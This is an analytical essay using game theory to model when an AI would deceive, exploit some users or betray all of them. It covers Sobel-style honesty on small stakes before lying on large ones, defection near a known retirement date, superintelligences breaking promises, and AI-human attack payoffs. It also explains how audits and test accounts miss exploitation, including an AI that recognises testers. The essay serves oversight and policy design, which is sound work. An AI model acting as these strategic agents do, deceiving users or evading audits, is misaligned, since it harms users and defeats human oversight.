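People usually guard against a badly behaved AI by checking it, which takes time. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often. In its model, each developer makes either safe or unsafe AI, and each user deals with one developer for ten rounds. Some users always adopt the AI without checking, and some never adopt it. Others check every round and stop using an AI that turns out to be unsafe. A fourth group checks until it has seen three safe rounds, then checks only a quarter of the time. A fifth group stays away after three unsafe rounds and only occasionally checks whether the developer has improved.

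With the paper's main numbers, a user gains 4 per round from a safe AI and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. Developers earn 4 per round when people use their AI, minus 0.5 if they make it safe or a penalty of 0.1 if they don't. A safe developer therefore earns 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 per round from users who never check, but averages only 0.39 from those who check, because they leave after the first of the ten rounds. These payoffs imply that being unsafe is more profitable only if more than about 89% of adopters never check, so a small minority of careful users can give a developer enough reason to keep its AI safe for everyone.

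But each of those careful users has a reason to stop. As long as developers are safe, she pays for checks that find nothing, while people who never check get the full 4. In simulations where strategies that earn more become more common, the outcome depends on the cost of a check:

- When checks are cheap, developers settle on safe AI.
- At a cost of 0.5, the market goes through cycles. Users stop checking, developers become unsafe, checking becomes common again, and safety recovers.
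- At a cost of 1, users stop checking, developers become unsafe, and most users then give up on AI altogether.

Bashir and colleagues also simulate users and developers who learn by trial and error. Safety lasts longer in this version because random experimentation keeps some users checking. When agents try a random strategy 10% of the time, 56% of developers are still safe even at a cost of 2 per check. A penalty for unsafe AI has a more direct effect if it exceeds the cost of making the AI safe, because developers lose by being unsafe even if nobody checks.

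The model assumes that a check reveals the truth, but checks often failed to do so for the hard questions in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. It also assumes that a developer treats all users alike, which is the only reason careful users protect the others. If an AI could instead tell from past conversations who checks its answers, then with the same payoffs it would earn 3.9 rather than 3.5 per round from each user who never checks. It would therefore exploit those users even if 99% of the others checked everything.

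## When does exploiting everyone at once pay more than keeping a good name?

An AI that exploits a few people in secret keeps everyone else's trust. If it exploits all its users at once, they will probably find out, so it has to weigh one large gain against losing their trust.

Let g be the extra amount the AI earns in the round when it betrays its users, and ℓ the amount it loses in each later round because they guard. The later losses have weights δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which add up to δ/(1 − δ). A strategic AI therefore betrays its users if

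g > ℓ × δ/(1 − δ).

This is the leakage rule when exposure is certain, with the future loss written out. Rearranging it shows that good conduct holds if δ is at least g/(g + ℓ).

| One-off gain | Loss in each later round | Lowest δ at which good conduct holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.9999 |

The first row is the assistant game, with the same threshold as before. The third and fourth rows have the same threshold because only the ratio of gain to loss matters. An AI that barely needs its users' trust is as hard to restrain as one with a huge prize in front of it. (The formula assumes that users never forgive. If the AI can win them back, it loses less, and may spend and rebuild their trust in cycles.)

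For an owner who values income a year away at 80% of income today, a steady income that lasts forever is worth about as much as four and a half years of that income paid today. Betraying everyone therefore pays only if it earns more than about four and a half years of the profit that depends on users' trust. Ordinary exploitation rarely earns that much. With the payoffs of the assistant game, betrayal would pay only if the AI could exploit everyone for more than three years before they noticed.

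A business model that restrains an assistant that answers questions may not restrain one that makes payments. Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant earns its owner $5 a month per user and could take $2,000 from each user's bank account. If the future profit from a loyal user is worth about $270 today, taking the money would pay more than seven times as much, assuming no legal penalties.

### The adviser who is honest about small things

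In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), a listener has to decide whether to trust an adviser who may be a friend, who wants what the listener wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. An enemy can become credible by giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point it gains more by exploiting that credibility than by preserving it. It tells the truth while the stakes are low and deceives the listener when they are high.

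In a simplified example, a listener gets advice on a series of questions from an adviser who is either a friend or an enemy. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend. Each question has a stake s, which both sides know. The stake is 1 for nine questions in ten and 20 for the rest. If she follows true advice, she gains s and an enemy loses s. If she follows a lie, she loses s and the enemy gains s. If she ignores the advice, both get 0. She learns afterwards whether the advice was true, and she never again follows an adviser who has lied.

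When the stake is s, the enemy gains 2s more today by lying than by telling the truth, but it loses the listener's trust. At δ = 0.98, that trust is worth about 9.1 to the enemy, so it lies whenever the stake is above about 4.6. It gives good advice on every small question and lies on the first large one, which comes after ten questions on average. The listener still follows the advice on that question, because there is a 60% chance that the adviser is a friend, so she expects to gain 4.

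Her belief is still 60% when the large question arrives, however many small ones the adviser has answered truthfully. A friend and an enemy answer small questions in the same way, so she can't learn from the answers which one she has. By analogy, years of good recipes and well-drafted emails may be weak evidence of whether an assistant would give honest advice on selling a house. They do help rule out an assistant that is careless or too impatient to wait for a larger prize.

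One lie ends the relationship in this example because the listener knows it was a lie. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* extends Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is unreliable, such as stock market gurus. An opportunist can then manipulate prices repeatedly without being fully found out, because bad advice may be an honest mistake. Suppose an adviser's information is right 80% of the time, and an enemy always reports the opposite of what it believes. If the listener is 90% sure the adviser is honest, one wrong answer lowers that only to 69%, and the listener keeps following the advice.

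### Small stakes first

High stakes today give an AI more to gain by betraying its users, but if it expects higher stakes later, it also has more to lose. If the stakes in the assistant game grow by a factor h each round, hδ replaces δ in the formula. An AI with a δ of 0.4 would exploit users at constant stakes. It would serve them if it expected the stakes to keep growing by half each round, but exploit them once it expected the growth to stop.

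Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) use this effect in *Starting small to communicate* to work out how a relationship should develop. In their model, one person has information and another, who may be secretly biased, makes the decisions. (With an AI agent, the user would supply the facts and the agent would decide what to do.) If the decision-maker ever acts on the bias, the informed person stops sharing useful information. When the possible bias is large and the decision-maker's initial reputation is poor enough, the best equilibrium for both sides, among those the paper considers, starts with minor decisions and moves on to more important ones.

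The stakes rise at a rate that leaves a biased decision-maker indifferent between behaving well and revealing its bias. It therefore sometimes reveals its bias early, when little is at stake, and each time it doesn't, its reputation improves. If the possible bias is larger, the stakes need to start smaller and grow faster. Atakan and colleagues also find that both sides want to spread the total stakes over as many rounds as possible. When the bias is large, the stakes stay very small for a long time and then rise quickly towards the end.

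This supports the common practice of giving an AI agent small tasks before large ones, but that practice leaves the largest temptation until last, when a biased agent no longer needs to be trusted. In the model, the informed person accepts that risk because even a biased decision-maker is worth informing. If the last decision could ruin her, she would have reason to expose the bias early or never hand over that decision. The points about AI agents and ruinous decisions are inferences from the model.

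### What happens near the end

The chain store game showed that a reputation can hold until a fixed number of rounds before the end. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, work through a five-round case in which a board repeatedly decides whether to appoint someone whose politics are uncertain. The candidate's payoffs are exactly those of the AI in the assistant game, and the board, like the user, needs a better than even chance of good conduct. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the candidate prefers to behave well. In the terms of the assistant game, the equilibrium looks like this:

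| Round | Reputation at the start | A strategic AI serves | The user relies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1/3 | Always | Always |
| 4 | 1/3 | Half the time | Always |
| 5, if the AI served in round 4 | 1/2 | Never | Half the time |
| 5, if the AI exploited in round 4 | 0 | Never | Never |

In round 4, the strategic AI can serve and earn 2, then earn an average of 2 more in round 5 by exploiting a user who relies half the time. Or it can exploit in round 4 and earn 3, then get 1 from the last user, who guards. Both choices give it 4, so it is willing to mix between them. Without discounting, it earns 10 over the five rounds, twice what it would earn if users knew its type.

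As in the chain store game, adding rounds only makes the first stage longer. If the prior is 1% instead of one in three, the mixing starts with seven rounds left. A strategic AI then has only about a 1% chance of reaching the last round without having exploited anyone, and users can't tell exactly when the exploitation will start.

If an AI cares only about what it achieves while in service, a published retirement date could therefore weaken its incentive to protect its reputation some time before the date arrives. The date would matter much less if the long-run player were the developer, whose last round comes when it leaves the business.

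Replacement at an unknown time has a smaller effect, because every round might be followed by another. It still lowers δ. In the earlier example, where the AI has a one-in-six chance of being replaced each month, δ falls from 0.98 to about 0.82. The gain needed to make betrayal worthwhile then falls from the value of 49 months of trust to that of about four and a half.

### Needing users less, and reasons to hold back

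Trust can also lose its value while the AI is still in service. A developer depends less on trust if its users can't easily leave or if most of its income comes from elsewhere. An AI with its own goals would depend less on users if it could get money, computing power and skilled work without their consent. Either situation reduces ℓ, and as ℓ approaches zero, the required δ approaches 1.

ℓ is larger when people other than the victims also react to a betrayal. Suppose ten groups of equal size use the same AI, and it could gain 100 by betraying one of them. If only the victims react, ℓ is 1 and the AI behaves well only if δ is at least 0.990. If all ten groups react, ℓ is 10 and δ only has to be at least 0.909. Bystanders add to ℓ only if they believe the AI could betray them too and the AI still needs something from them.

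Uncertainty about success reduces the expected gain. If an attempt to take 100 has a 20% chance of success and costs the AI its users' trust either way, the expected gain is 20 and the threshold for δ falls to about 0.952. If failure also brings a penalty of 25, the expected gain is

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 25 = 0,

and betrayal doesn't pay at any δ above zero. Many future dealings matter as well, because they raise the multiplier, but only if the AI expects to take part in them.

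### Yudkowsky and Soares on promises from a superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that none of this would restrain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a deal in which people let a young AI grow while they can still shut it down. In return, the AI would later devote a large share of the universe's resources to a future people would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should refuse, because the AI wouldn't keep its side.

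Yudkowsky and Soares argue first that an AI probably won't value promises for their own sake. They say people evolved a dislike of cheating because a good reputation was useful, and because a general instinct was easier for natural selection to produce than a calculation of when reputation matters. Training an AI is a different process and is unlikely to produce the same instinct. Even if it did produce some attachment to promises, they expect this to turn into something strange and unhelpful as the AI matured.

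It would also have no practical reason to keep its word, since nobody could punish it. They compare this to the last round of a repeated game, and to European powers that broke treaties with Native American tribes once those tribes could no longer resist. The Europeans still had other treaty partners, but the expected damage to their reputation evidently didn't stop them.

The prospect of mutual benefit doesn't solve the problem either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a developer whose rival is two months from building an AI that would destroy both humanity and the developer's own AI. The developer's AI badly wants a deal and may sincerely promise to keep it. But people can't tell whether it is lying, or mistaken about what it will do once it is far more intelligent. A buyer has the same trouble with a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At $8,000, she should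 buy only if the chance that it works is above 80%, and the seller's promise doesn't change that chance.

Sufficiently capable agents could make binding deals by examining how each other make decisions. MIRI's researchers designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even in a game played once. They need no reputation, because each responds to how the other makes decisions instead of to its record. People can't yet examine an AI this way, and they would also have to do something harder, which is to work out how its more intelligent successor would decide.

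### Testing the argument against the formula

If the AI no longer needs people and they can't retaliate, ℓ is zero and any gain is enough. The formula therefore supports the conclusion once these premises hold. Patience doesn't help either, because the gain is no longer a single payment. Suppose keeping the promise costs the AI r in every round, starting today, and breaking it costs the AI human cooperation worth ℓ per round from the next round on. The AI then breaks its promise if

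r > δℓ.

A very patient AI therefore keeps the promise only if people contribute more than the AI gives up to support them. Even useful workers could fail that test if the AI had a better use for the land and energy they need.

This argument only works if the AI is very sure of success, though, particularly when the promise is small. Suppose the AI has promised people a share s of its resources, and there is a chance q that it will lose everything if it breaks the promise. It keeps 1 − s by honouring the promise and expects 1 − q by breaking it, so it breaks the promise only if q is less than s. It would break a promise of 10% if it were more than 90% sure that it wouldn't be punished, but to break a promise of one part in a million, it would have to be more than 99.9999% sure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence wouldn't give up even a small amount of resources to keep a promise,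 which assumes that it could be that certain. It might become that certain by waiting until nobody could threaten it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that AI won't value promises also matters, because reputation stops working near the end of the chain store game, and then only an AI that really prefers to serve will do so. They expect no superintelligence to be of that type, but they base this on an analogy with evolution and a prediction about training. No experiment has tested it on a superintelligence. They allow that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if trained to talk like honourable people. But they regard the later, smarter version as a different person, much as most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. If so, the weaker AI's good conduct is poor evidence of what will happen when the stakes are highest, as in Sobel's model.

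### Salib and Goldstein on trade and rights

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein are more optimistic about AIs that are powerful but not overwhelmingly so. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) starts with a single encounter between humanity and an AI with different goals. Each chooses whether to leave the other alone or attack it by trying to disempower it permanently. Humanity's payoff is listed first.

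| | AI attacks | AI leaves humanity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humanity leaves the AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack, even though both would be better off at peace. Reputation can't help as things stand, because a successful attack ends the game.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights to own property and make contracts. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades, and either side would lose the benefits of future trade if it attacked the other. Without these rights, people could take whatever an AI earned, so it would have little to lose by attacking.

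The formula shows how much trade this requires. If the other side is peaceful, an attack gains 2,000. Suppose that peace also brings each side trade worth t in every later round. Peace is then better if

t × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2,000,

which means that t must be at least about 20 when δ is 0.99, or 41 when it is 0.98. Trade doesn't have to be worth much in each round if it lasts. But even then, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0. The rights make peace possible, and each side must still believe that the other wants it.

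Repetition doesn't guarantee that belief. Wolitzky describes a 1997 result by Cripps and Thomas about two equally patient players who each get 1 if both choose the same good action and 0 otherwise. Each player has some chance of being committed to that action. If that chance is small enough and both players are patient enough, there is still an equilibrium in which they earn almost nothing. Humanity and a long-lived AI may be closer to this case than to one patient player facing a stream of users.

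The proposal therefore works only if the AI keeps gaining from human cooperation and can't win so easily that an attack is worth more than the trade it gives up. Someone must also be able to enforce the rights, even against a government that would rather confiscate the AI's property, because otherwise the AI can't count on future trade. None of these conditions would hold for long if the AI could ignore the courts.

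### Where the two arguments collide

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI that people could still defeat, while Yudkowsky and Soares consider one that they couldn't. Both could be right about their own case. They disagree about whether people and an AI they could still defeat can keep cooperating if everyone expects that people will later be unable to defeat it.

As in the chain store game, a little uncertainty can sustain cooperation that backward induction seems to rule out. Wolitzky notes that when two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, they cooperate until the last few rounds if there is a small chance that each is committed to tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. So trade between people and an AI might go well for a long time even if both expected it to end. But the last round with an AI could decide who controls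 everything, while the last rounds of the chain store game have no higher stakes than the others.

Expecting a second stage also affects the two sides differently. An AI that expects to grow stronger has reason to behave well now and attack later, when it is more likely to succeed, while people have reason to attack early. Suppose they expect the AI to stop needing them after 30 rounds. At δ = 0.99, trade worth 50 per round until then is worth about 1,290 to them today, less than the 2,000 they would gain by attacking a peaceful AI now, even before subtracting what they would lose at the end. If the AI foresees this, it has reason to attack first. Enforceable rights can't remove the fear of attack unless people also expect those rights to remain enforceable against a much stronger AI.

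## What would make fair treatment of every user the most profitable conduct?

Under the leakage rule, treating every user fairly is the most profitable conduct only if the AI's gain from exploiting a user, g, is less than its expected loss from exposure, qL, even for the users who are most lucrative or least likely to be heard. A measure can lower g, raise the chance of exposure q or the resulting loss L, or add a separate loss that occurs even if no other user hears about the case. The effects on an AI described here are inferred from the theory, and the numbers are invented unless they come from a law or a named work.

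### What random checks can find

Audits raise q, because an auditor may notice exploitation that the victim missed. If a share e of conversations are exploitative, the chance that n random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

If 2% of conversations are exploitative, checking 100 gives about an 87% chance of including at least one. If only one in 100,000 is exploitative, checking 1,000 gives about a 1% chance. At a service with 1.2 billion weekly users who have one conversation each, that lower rate would still affect 12,000 people a week. Auditors would have to read about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including one case.

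Auditors are more likely to find mistreatment if they know which group of users to sample. In the table, the overall rate is still one in 100,000, but all the victims are assumed to belong to the group that auditors sample.

| Where auditors take 1,000 conversations | Exploitative share there | Chance of including at least one | Chance of recognising one, if reviewers spot a tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
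| All users | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| A group with 1% of conversations | 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| A group with 0.1% of conversations | 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Auditors can also choose the wrong groups to compare. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, one model learned to exploit users whose notes said they liked red. An audit by age or income might have missed this.

False alarms add to the work. The detector that Jiang and colleagues trained was right 79% of the time. If it were equally accurate on fair and exploitative conversations, it would flag about 8 of the 10 exploitative ones in the last row's sample and about 208 of the 990 fair ones, so someone would have to read about 216 conversations to find those 8.

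Detection deters an AI only if what it loses when caught grows with the number of victims. Suppose auditors read 1,000 of every million conversations and recognise half of the exploitation they read. If the AI exploits one person for a gain of 1, they have a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching it, so a loss of 2,500 is enough to deter it. If it exploits 20,000 people, they almost certainly catch it, but it gains 20,000 and still loses only 2,500.

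Test accounts avoid some of these problems. A tester asks the same questions from two accounts whose profiles differ in one detail, then compares the answers. The evidence is the difference between the two sets of answers, so nobody has to judge whether a single answer is harmful. Suppose an assistant recommends a sponsored product to 50% of careful shoppers and 60% of careless ones. With about 385 questions from each profile, testers have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If the gap is two percentage points, they need about 9,800 questions per profile.

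This method fails if the AI recognises the testers, because it then has the same reason to treat them well as it has to treat a journalist well. A tester's new account also lacks the months of conversation from which an AI might learn that a real person is lonely or never checks anything. Testers could keep accounts going for longer, but that makes each one more expensive.

### Pooling complaints and transcripts

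Pooling complaints turns private histories into a public record, and sorting them by group makes them far more informative. In the earlier example, exploiting 20,000 of a million people raised total daily complaints only from 100 to 118, with one in a thousand of those exploited complaining. If those 20,000 people form a recognisable group, its daily complaints rise from 2 to 20, which would stand out within a day.

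Shared transcripts can help a victim see that her bad outcome was more than bad luck. An airline customer who accepts a voucher may think she got reasonable advice until she reads that others on the same cancelled flight got a refund. But victims who don't suspect anything have no reason to complain or compare answers, so neither measure helps them.

### A rating that shows less

A full but noisy record eventually destroys a strategic AI's reputation, so more detail is not always better. *Sustainable reputations with rating systems* (Ekmekci, 2011) shows that the ratings agency described earlier can prevent this by revealing only its current rating. If there is some initial chance that the seller is a suitable commitment type, some system with a limited number of ratings has an equilibrium in which the seller can expect nearly its Stackelberg payoff after every history, not just at the start.

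A simple example, which is not the paper's system, shows why a coarse rating can preserve a reputation. Suppose that 10% of AIs are committed to serving. A committed AI has the top rating 95% of the time, and a strategic one, which mostly serves in order to keep that rating, has it 90% of the time. A user who sees the top rating puts the chance of commitment at 10.5%, and one who sees the lower rating puts it at 5.3%. A user who arrives ten years later and sees only the current rating makes the same estimate. She can't combine thousands of past ratings to work out which type the AI is, so the AI always has a reputation worth protecting.

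Ekmekci shows that without the chance of commitment, withholding information can't improve the payoffs players can reach. If signals are 70% accurate, as in the earlier example, a coarse rating without that chance would give the AI a payoff of at most 1.25.

Pei gives a related reason to withhold the order of past events from users. Users who don't know the order can't punish the long-run player only after one particular history, so they punish it in more situations. This can deter it from building a reputation in order to exploit it.

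The choice of rating system also affects who benefits. Ekmekci constructs some ratings that make almost all buyers better off and the seller worse off, so a developer designing its own rating would have no reason to choose one of those. But it isn't necessarily a problem if the rated company pays the rater. Vong (2019), in *The Dual Role of Ratings*, proves that a rating designed to extract the company's entire net surplus as payment can fully remove the company's temptation to shirk. He also finds that the ratings that maximise the surplus of the company and its market are opaque, which would make it hard for users to check the rater's work.

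A coarse rating for AI has two further weaknesses. If someone archives old ratings, users can reconstruct much of the history that the system was meant to hide. And if the rating is based on average conduct, the AI can still exploit some users while treating most of them well. A rater could instead give the top rating only if the AI treats every group well. But if the rater tests 20 groups, and each test has an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing a fair AI, that AI would lose the top rating about 18% of the time, so the rater would need larger samples or a second test.

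The rater must also decide whether to name the group that failed. In the assistant game, as with the averages discussed earlier, a notice that the AI exploits one unnamed group in ten changes nothing, while naming the group leads its members to guard. For severe harm, an anonymous notice can have the larger effect. If users rely only when the risk is below 10%, and the AI exploits one of five equal groups, an anonymous notice makes everyone guard. The developer then loses five times as much reliance as it would if the group were named, but the victims don't know whether the warning is about them.

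### Disclosing and changing what the AI earns

The insurance example showed that users can learn from a record of recommendations only if they know what the AI gains from each one. Disclosing commissions and recommendation rules gives them this information. Disclosure works best when each sponsored recommendation has a label, because users can then check those and rely on the rest.

Disclosure doesn't lower g, and it may only confirm that users are right to be suspicious. Changing how the owner earns money can do more. The insurer in that example averaged 1.5 from matching people to the right cover and 2.5 from reversing the match. If it had to refund r whenever it sold comprehensive cover to someone who didn't need it, reversing the match would earn it (5 − r)/2, so the correct match would pay better once r was above 2. If only one unsuitable sale in twenty led to a refund, each refund would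 have to be above 40.

### Proving which model is running

A developer can make its conduct easier to predict by committing to a particular version of a model and letting users verify that they are getting it. It could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Secure hardware could then certify that each answer came from the model with that fingerprint. If a new model inherited its predecessor's record, users would know that the model had changed and that they should stop relying on the old evidence. A user could also confirm that she is talking to the model that auditors tested.

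The fingerprint has to cover more than the weights, because a hidden instruction was enough to make the models in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues promote the worse option with their weights unchanged. Even if the fingerprint included the standing instructions, a verified model could still follow a rule that exploits a few people, using its memory of each user to apply it. Audits are therefore still necessary, though verification makes them more useful.

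### Making the developer pay the victim

Liability to individuals works even if nobody else changes their behaviour. Let c be the chance that a victim recovers damages D. The AI then exploits her if

g > qL + cD.

In the earlier table, the AI gained 50 by exploiting a widower with a pension to invest, and it expected to lose 5 through exposure. If one such victim in ten recovers damages, the award has to be above 450 to deter the AI, or nine times its gain. The shopper who never checks is harder to protect. The AI gains 2 from her and expects to lose 0.1, so if only one shopper like her in a thousand makes a claim, damages have to be above 1,900. Compensation that only returns what a victim lost will therefore deter little when few victims notice.

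### What the law covers in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general rule against selective exploitation. The ban in Article 5(1)(b), as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, covers AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or group "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It applies only if the system has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and requires a case-by-case assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

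The text of the ban suits the problem well because it covers harm to a single person and requires no proof of a harmful aim if the effect is harmful. The ban could therefore apply to a model that learned from user ratings to exploit people, even if its developer never intended this.

The European Commission's non-binding guidelines help show how far the ban extends. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* includes financial and psychological harm among the kinds that count. Freshfields mentions certain AI insurance pricing that exploits people's circumstances to charge those on lower incomes more. But Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion". An airline assistant that uses a customer's money trouble to talk her into a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund might meet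 the vulnerability condition, but it is unclear whether losing $270 is significant harm. A shopper who never checks doesn't obviously have any of the listed vulnerabilities.

California regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover the airline assistant. The state's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That figure can't show whether an assistant treated some users worse, since a rise could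 mean more distress or better detection. A draft described in a California Assembly analysis also required regular outside audits with published summaries, but the final law does not.

A second law, Adam's Law, goes much further for people under 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the statute, which requires operators to take reasonable measures against certain conduct in conversations with children, including disproportionate flattery, discouraging breaks, and asking for purchases framed as necessary to keep the relationship going. Operators must label any advertising shown to a child and may not target it using personal information about the child in a conversation.

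Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A developer that gained $50 from each child it deliberately mistreated would lose money on average if the chance of a full penalty exceeded 1 in 300. Children and parents can sue for actual damages over some violations, but financial harm must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must amount to serious distress, so penalizing small harms to many children depends on a prosecutor.

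Adam's Law also requires independent audits. Existing chatbots must have their first by January 2029, but operators with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditor must report on the operator's policies, controls and tests of its safeguards. The statute doesn't require the auditor to sample conversations or compare how the chatbot treats different groups, so an operator could pass while its chatbot exploited a few children whom the operator's tests missed.

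The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires audits, but for a different kind of harm. Large developers of the most computing-intensive models must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The main threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that took $2,000 from each of 400,000 users would cause $800 million in losses, which is below that threshold. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

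| Law | Does it reach the treatment of one user? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Yes, if the AI exploits a listed vulnerability and significant harm is likely |
| California's 2025 chatbot law | Partly, through crisis protocols and the right to sue |
| Adam's Law | Yes, for listed conduct towards children |
| Illinois act | Rarely, for example if a developer loses control of a model and it injures someone |

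California may eventually add broader audits. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that in September Newsom signed a separate measure requiring the state to create rules for independent organisations that evaluate AI. Those rules could require comparisons between user groups, which none of the other state laws described here requires.

### Privacy and the shared record

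A record detailed enough to show that an assistant exploits only some users is likely to contain the facts that made those users exploitable. An auditor checking whether an assistant takes advantage of grieving people has to find out who is grieving, and anyone who wanted to exploit those people could use the same information. Removing names may not be enough, because the details of a conversation about an illness or a divorce can identify someone.

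Adding random noise to a survey can protect the people who answer it while still revealing common mistreatment. Suppose each user tosses a coin before answering. If it lands heads, she says truthfully whether the AI exploited her, and if it lands tails, a second toss decides her answer. Nobody can be sure from her answer whether she was exploited, but 25% of users will say yes if the AI exploited nobody, and 26% if it exploited 2% of them. About 15,000 answers are enough to detect that difference reliably. If the AI exploited one user in 100,000, the survey would need about 59 billion answers, several times the world's population. The survey also misses victims who don't know they were exploited.

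Detecting rare exploitation therefore requires someone to read real conversations, preferably a few auditors bound to secrecy. The Illinois and California laws both let companies restrict how auditors copy or remove material. But if the findings also stay secret, they can't affect reputation. Adam's Law requires operators to publish a high-level summary, but a full audit report submitted to the attorney general is confidential. The legislature justified this by the need to protect companies' proprietary information, not the children in the conversations. An auditor could publish the rate of exploitation in each large group of users, and the number of conversations checked, without releasing any transcripts.

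By 2028, California's attorney general must set up a way for consumers to submit complaints about companion chatbots. The statute doesn't require the complaints to be published, so they may help prosecutors without warning future users.

Privacy rules can also protect users directly by limiting what an AI knows about them. Adam's Law requires operators to turn off a chatbot's memory of past conversations for children by default, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. Without that memory, a chatbot has less information to work out which child is lonely or easily persuaded. An operator that doesn't want to determine its users' ages can apply the children's protections to everyone. It then doesn't need to know who is vulnerable, but adults also get a default limit of two hours a day unless the operator knows they are not children.
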